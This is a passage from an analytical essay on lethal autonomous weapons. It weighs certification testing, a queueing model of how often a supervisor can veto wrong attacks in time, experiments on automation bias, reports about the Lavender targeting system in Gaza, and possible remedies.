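In 2004 Cummings wanted designers to preserve the operator's sense of responsibility for the attack, but by 2019 she was prepared to do without an operator during the attack if the weapon had passed its tests. Her laboratory's findings on automation bias and boredom may help explain the change, since they suggest that an operator's presence is a weak safeguard.

Her view of bans changed as well. In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025), she argued that nobody should use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, to control or guide any weapon. These models can produce false answers that look as convincing as true ones, which is dangerous when lives depend on them. This fits her 2017 concern about uncertainty and the idea that a weapon should have to pass its tests before entering service. But a ban goes further than certification, because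 it would apply even to a future model that passed the tests.

### Objections to certification

Testers cannot reproduce everything that might happen in a war. Even for a single well-defined situation, proving that an error is rare takes a very large number of trials. If a weapon makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, its true error rate is, with 95 per cent confidence, below about

3 / *n*.

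Testers would need 3,000 flawless trials to show that a weapon attacks the wrong target less than once in 1,000 encounters. To show that a new system makes mistakes less often than the Patriot, which made two in about 41,000 sorties, they would need around 60,000 encounters without a mistake.

Simulation can supply the numbers, but the result applies only to conditions like those in the simulation. To simulate the unusual combination of faults behind the Tornado shootdown, a tester would have had to think of it before it happened. The enemy will also look for situations that the testers missed. In such a situation, every copy of the software may make the same mistake, while human crews are less likely to all make the same mistake at once.

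Software also changes after testing. The US directive requires that forces be able to reprogram a weapon quickly to correct unintended behaviour, but a correction can introduce a new fault, so the directive also calls for more testing after changes. In a war there will be pressure to send out the correction before it is tested. The directive's waiver could also let a new weapon skip senior review in wartime.

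The Pentagon's record gives some reason to doubt that it would keep up with this work. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six officials had identified risks in using their systems in operations, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the systems after deployment. A certificate is much less useful if nobody checks whether the weapon performs in use as it did in tests. By February, the Pentagon had also filled only three of the ten authorised posts in the division that helps teach its responsible AI guidelines. The survey covered ten of more than 300 projects, some at an early stage, so it cannot show how common these gaps are.

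Another objection is that certification may leave nobody answerable for a wrong attack. Suppose a certified drone hits a school bus in a village. The operator followed the procedure, the commander relied on the certificate, the testers had never heard of the village, and the manufacturer met the specification. Each can honestly say that the fault lies elsewhere.

Having people make the decision does not guarantee accountability either. People chose the target in Kabul in 2021, and the Pentagon punished none of them. Certification could even make responsibility clearer if an official had to sign for a weapon and state exactly where and against which targets it was safe to use. A commander who used it outside those limits would then be at fault.

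But a certificate can only describe how a weapon performs over many attacks. Whether a particular attack is lawful depends on who is nearby and how important the target is at that moment. A drone that identifies military trucks correctly 99.9 per cent of the time might still attack one parked beside a crowded clinic. Unless the weapon can judge whether an attack is lawful, the certificate has to confine it to places where that judgement will not be needed. In practice, this would bring certification close to the Red Cross's limits on where and when people may use such weapons.

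The argument for certification is strongest for defences that have to act faster than people can. A missile flying at twice the speed of sound covers about ten kilometres in 15 seconds. An operator might manage to approve one interception in that time. If 20 missiles arrive together, the operator has three-quarters of a second for each, which is barely enough to react and too little to check anything. Requiring an operator to check and approve each interception would mean losing the ship or the base, and approving all 20 without checking would not be meaningful control.

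For these systems, a person can make the important decision earlier, by choosing when to switch the weapon to automatic and when to switch it back. A ship's captain under missile attack in open sea has good reason to switch to automatic, because almost anything approaching at that speed is hostile. The Patriot commanders of 2003 had days to decide whether automatic mode was appropriate with so many friendly aircraft in the sky.

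## Can a supervisor stop a wrong attack in time?

When a weapon works by exception, the supervisor's veto is the last safeguard against a wrong attack. To use it, the supervisor has to finish checking the target before the veto period ends, recognise that the target is wrong, and be willing to overrule the machine. The chances of success at each step multiply:

wrong attacks stopped = checks finished in time × errors recognised × errors then vetoed.

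A supervisor who succeeds at each step 80 per cent of the time therefore stops only about half of the wrong attacks.

### Ten weapons and a 30-second veto

In this invented example, a supervisor oversees ten weapons. Each proposes a target every five minutes on average, so the supervisor gets a new proposal about every 30 seconds. Checking a proposal takes 20 seconds on average, and each weapon attacks 30 seconds after proposing a target unless the supervisor vetoes the attack. The supervisor is therefore busy 67 per cent of the time, just within the 70 per cent limit suggested by the Tomahawk experiments.

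The staffing looks adequate, but most checks finish too late. In the simplest queueing model, with one supervisor, random arrivals and random check times, the chance of finishing in time is

chance = 1 − e^(−*v* × (1/*s* − 1/*a*)),

where *v* is the veto period, *s* the average length of a check and *a* the average gap between proposals. Here the chance is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39 per cent. An average proposal waits 40 seconds before the supervisor gets to it and then needs a 20-second check, so the answer comes after a minute, twice the veto period. If checking catches 70 per cent of errors and the supervisor vetoes all of those, about 28 per cent of wrong attacks are stopped.

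With 15 weapons, checking targets would take all of the supervisor's time. The queue would keep growing, and soon nearly every weapon would attack before anyone had checked its target.

The model is pessimistic in assuming that the supervisor checks every proposal in order, even after the weapon has attacked. If the display removed proposals that expired before the supervisor reached them, the supervisor would check about 54 per cent of the original ten weapons' proposals in time.

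In other respects it is too optimistic. It assumes that the supervisor never looks away, although most of the waiting in the MIT laboratory's four-drone experiment came from problems that people had not noticed. It also assumes that proposals arrive independently, but ten weapons that found the same convoy would send ten proposals at once, and the supervisor would finish one or two checks before all ten attacked. Doubtful targets probably take longer to check, so the supervisor would miss the deadline more often for wrong proposals than for right ones.

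The result is very different under management by consent, where no attack goes ahead without the supervisor's approval. If each proposal lapses after 30 seconds, only 12 per cent of wrong attacks go ahead, because the supervisor checks them in time but approves them by mistake. However, 61 per cent of correct attacks also lapse. If proposals stay open, no correct attack lapses, but 30 per cent of wrong attacks go ahead, and the target may move during the minute the supervisor takes on average to answer. A commander who keeps losing targets will probably press for faster approvals, and a supervisor who approves without checking won't stop any wrong attacks.

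### Recognising the error

The 70 per cent catch rate is an assumption, and experiments suggest that the real rate depends heavily on the task. Dunlap's drone operators had got used to accepting proposals that were usually correct, and they let more wrong ones through at higher levels of automation. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, in which the MIT group describes this 2006 work, doesn't give error rates, the number of operators or details of their training, so it is evidence that the problem exists but can't be used to estimate its size.

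Other research supports the idea that reliable automation makes people less careful. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), found that people followed bad advice more often when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A more accurate weapon can still make fewer wrong attacks, even if its supervisor catches a smaller share of its errors. If wrong proposals fell from 100 in 1,000 to ten, and the supervisor's catch rate fell from 70 to 20 per cent, the number of wrong attacks would still drop from 30 to eight.

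Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest of these experiments with about 9,000 adults in nine countries (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023). Participants had to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, each person did ten rounds with a limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds they then received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

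People changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a little more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people with a little knowledge are the most likely to rely on AI too much.

But changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong, so these figures measure reliance on advice rather than automation bias. The participants also had good reason to want help, since they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, barely better than the 2.5 expected from guessing.

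Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to check the advice, cadets changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, against 9 per cent for the public. Those percentages are of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. After adjustment for differences such as practice scores, cadets followed wrong advice about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent.

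The researchers suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the cadets' advantage, but accept that they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent correct in practice compared with the public's 52 per cent. A score from five practice rounds is a crude way to adjust for that difference in skill. The public took the test in 2022, before chatbots became common, so the cadets had probably seen far more AI mistakes.

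Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44 per cent of trials, and conclude that people reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice. This seems doubtful, because the 44 per cent probably includes many people who were right at first, heard the AI agree, and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues counted about as many trials as one would expect for all the easier rounds with AI advice, which is about twice the number in which the AI would have disagreed with the participant.

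People did much worse in an experiment on simulated drone strikes. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed 135 people a rapid series of eight aerial pictures, each marked for about two-thirds of a second with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard a humanlike robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot agreed or disagreed at random, but told them only that it could make mistakes.

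Participants' first answers were right 72 per cent of the time. When the robot disagreed, they reversed 62 per cent of their decisions about whether to kill, and the accuracy of their identifications fell to 54 per cent. They were more likely to change their minds when they had been unsure at first. It made no difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen.

The cadets could compare an aircraft's features with a guide, while Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a symbol that had already disappeared. It was reasonable for them to take a second opinion, since they did not know it was random. This suggests that a supervisor needs evidence independent of the weapon's own classification, such as clear video of the target. A supervisor who sees only an icon on a map is in much the same position as Holbrook's participants.

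### Overruling the machine

A supervisor may doubt a proposal and still let it go ahead. Experiments cannot easily separate this from a failure to see the error, but some show how often people accept a machine's answer that they would not have chosen themselves. In *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, participants saw the results of a scan and had to pick out a terrorist from several people. Without advice, practically nobody chose person C. When the researchers told another group that an AI had identified C, 35 per cent chose C, and many of them said they did so because AI does not make mistakes.

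Longer experience with a machine does not seem to make people immune to its influence. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months with an adviser that helped them gather intelligence and validate targets. The adviser was a robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. The cadets then had to choose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. When the adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing all the civilians, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a person.

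The adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed their answer again. Some might have changed it simply because the researchers asked again, and the study had no comparison group to test this. The dilemma also had no correct answer, so the study does not measure how often people accept an error. But it suggests that a moral judgement can depend on which advice the supervisor heard last, and that replacing the machine with a human adviser would not remove the problem.

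Israeli military personnel were more cautious about advice from a machine than advice from people. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 participants in two experiments, using a replica of a real system that recommends targets. Its abstract, quoted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike was likely to harm many civilians. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky describes what appears to be the same research, which he conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. He reports no evidence of automation bias, but stresses that this is one study with clear limits.

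This usefully challenges the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer recommends. But comparing approval rates does not show whether people notice errors. Suppose participants approve 80 per cent of strikes recommended by officers and 70 per cent of those recommended by software. They would be more wary of the software but could still be approving most of its mistakes.

Distrust of a machine can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues cite the US warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under stress, rejected the identification. The system did record a climbing aircraft with a civilian transponder code, while the crew believed a fighter was descending towards them. A supervisor therefore needs to know when the machine is likely to be right.

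As far as is known, none of these experiments tested people whose job is to approve targets. Cadets are not yet officers, and "military personnel" covers many occupations. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of wider research on AI advice, reports that most of the studies it covered used novices and that about a third only simulated the AI. Trained operators might catch more errors because they know what targets look like, or fewer because they have seen the system be right hundreds of times.

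### Reports of 20-second checks in Gaza

In April 2024 the magazine +972 published interviews with unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said it had marked up to 37,000 people early in the war. They said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, although they knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time.

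The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It called the system a database for cross-checking intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of checks lasting only seconds were probably wrong. Citing later Washington Post reporting, they say the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept. No official finding from 2025 or 2026 seems to have settled how long the checks took.

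The officers' account could be true even if the military described its rules accurately, since people under pressure may not follow the rules. What an officer checks also matters as much as how long the check takes. Checking whether a target is a man would catch cases where the system had marked a woman, but not cases where it had mistaken a male civilian for a fighter, so an officer could do this check perfectly and still miss most of the dangerous errors.

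Short checks also make very long target lists possible. One person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, but would need more than 6,000 hours, or about 770 eight-hour shifts, at ten minutes each. If the officers' account is right, the hurry came from the number of targets and from what commanders expected, not from a veto period, because no strike went ahead until somebody approved it.

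Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if commanders instruct their staff to trust software more than its accuracy justifies, a wrong strike results from that instruction rather than from any bias in the person who approves it. According to War on the Rocks (2026), software can also remove options before a commander sees them. In ordinary automation bias, the commander can see the alternatives but gives too much weight to the recommended one. If the software has filtered out the alternatives, a careful commander can still reject the proposal but may never learn that there was a better one.

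This may partly explain why *Black Box Warfare* found that soldiers were cautious, while the reports from Gaza describe routine approval. A person in an experiment has no superior waiting for more targets, knows that researchers are watching, and kills nobody by approving a strike. The experiment shows how soldiers judge a recommendation when they have a chance to consider it, but an army can organise the work so that they rarely have that chance.

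### What could improve the odds

Many remedies for automation bias give the supervisor more to do, which takes time that the veto period may not allow. The table applies several changes to the example of ten weapons. The higher catch rates in the third and fourth rows are guesses about how well the remedies might work.

| Change | Checks finished in time | Errors caught by a check | Wrong attacks stopped |
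|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 70% | 28% |
| Remove expired proposals from the queue | 54% | 70% | 38% |
| Add an explanation that takes five seconds to read | 18% | 90% | 16% |
| Add one deliberate test error for every ten real proposals | 33% | 80% | 26% |
| Double the veto period to 60 seconds | 63% | 70% | 44% |
| Halve the number of weapons to five | 63% | 70% | 44% |
| Give the supervisor one weapon | 75% | 70% | 53% |

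Explanations work badly here because the supervisor has little spare time. An explanation that adds five seconds to each proposal raises the supervisor's utilisation from 67 to 83 per cent and makes the queue much longer. Even if it made every check perfect, the supervisor would stop only 18 per cent of wrong attacks. If attacks needed the supervisor's consent and had no deadline, the same explanation would raise the share stopped from 70 to 90 per cent, but the average answer would take two and a half minutes instead of one.

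It is also uncertain whether explanations improve judgement. In the Israeli research, more detailed information removed the difference in approval between human and AI recommendations. *Black Box Warfare* reports in its abstract that explanations encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. However, approving more AI recommendations makes people better supervisors only if the extra strikes are correct. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found the most effective designs made people question the output and verify it independently. Explanations that were too simple or took too much mental effort could increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who knew little about AI.

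Showing a supervisor how uncertain the software is could help them decide which proposals need a longer look. The aircraft experiments tested a cruder version of this by telling participants that the adviser was either extensively tested or still in training. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told it was extensively tested. The young members of the public responded almost the same way to both descriptions, and in the full nine-country survey the description changed reliance on AI by only about two percentage points.

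The cadets' response is encouraging, but the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so it could not have helped them catch errors. A weapon would need to give a separate, accurate estimate of certainty for each target. Identifications rated 90 per cent certain would have to be right about nine times in ten. Estimates that were accurate in tests could be wrong against an enemy who had learned to disguise trucks, and the supervisor would then check some of the worst mistakes least carefully.

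Another remedy is to make supervisors record their own judgement before they see the computer's, so that the recommendation cannot shape their first impression. The aircraft experiments, Holbrook's drone task and Tossell's dilemma all used this procedure, but many people still changed their answers after seeing the computer's. None of these studies included a group that saw the advice first, so they do not show how much the precaution helped. The precaution would probably work better if supervisors who switched to the computer's answer also had to point to the evidence for it, though that would take still more time.

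Deliberate test errors address the habit that Dunlap's operators fell into. Airport security services already insert pictures of guns and bombs into X-ray images of luggage so that screeners keep expecting to find something. A weapons display could similarly propose a false target now and then and record whether the supervisor rejected it. None of the experiments described here tried this. In the illustration, the extra proposals delay the real ones, and the catch rate would have to rise from 70 to about 84 per cent to make up for the delay.

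Test errors would still be useful for measuring how often a supervisor catches mistakes. After 50 of them, a commander would know that rate to within about 13 percentage points, instead of assuming that the check works. The test errors would need to resemble the weapon's real mistakes, and the system would have to prevent the weapon from attacking a false target even if the supervisor approved it.

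Giving each supervisor fewer weapons is the most dependable remedy in the table because it gives them more time without requiring them to think differently. But even with one weapon, the supervisor misses almost half of the wrong attacks, because some checks take longer than 30 seconds and others do not reveal the error. A supervisor with very little to do may also stop paying attention, as people did in the MIT laboratory's four-hour experiment. A longer veto period helps as much as fewer weapons in this example and needs no extra staff, but it does not help against a missile that arrives in 15 seconds.

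Armed forces are moving towards fewer people per target. Kahn and colleagues report that a US Army unit using Maven, a system that helps find and identify targets, needed 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had relied on more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Shereshevsky imagines human analysts finding 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system finding 50 in a day. Checking each of the system's targets for half an hour would take 25 hours of work a day.

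One way to reduce that load is to limit what the software may propose. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany suggest permitting strikes based on such systems only against high-value targets, or presuming a strike illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. Their main aim is to prevent software from greatly expanding lawful destruction, but having fewer targets would also give supervisors more time for each one. Shereshevsky acknowledges that "high-value" is hard to define, and that a strict threshold could encourage defenders to place more forces among civilians.
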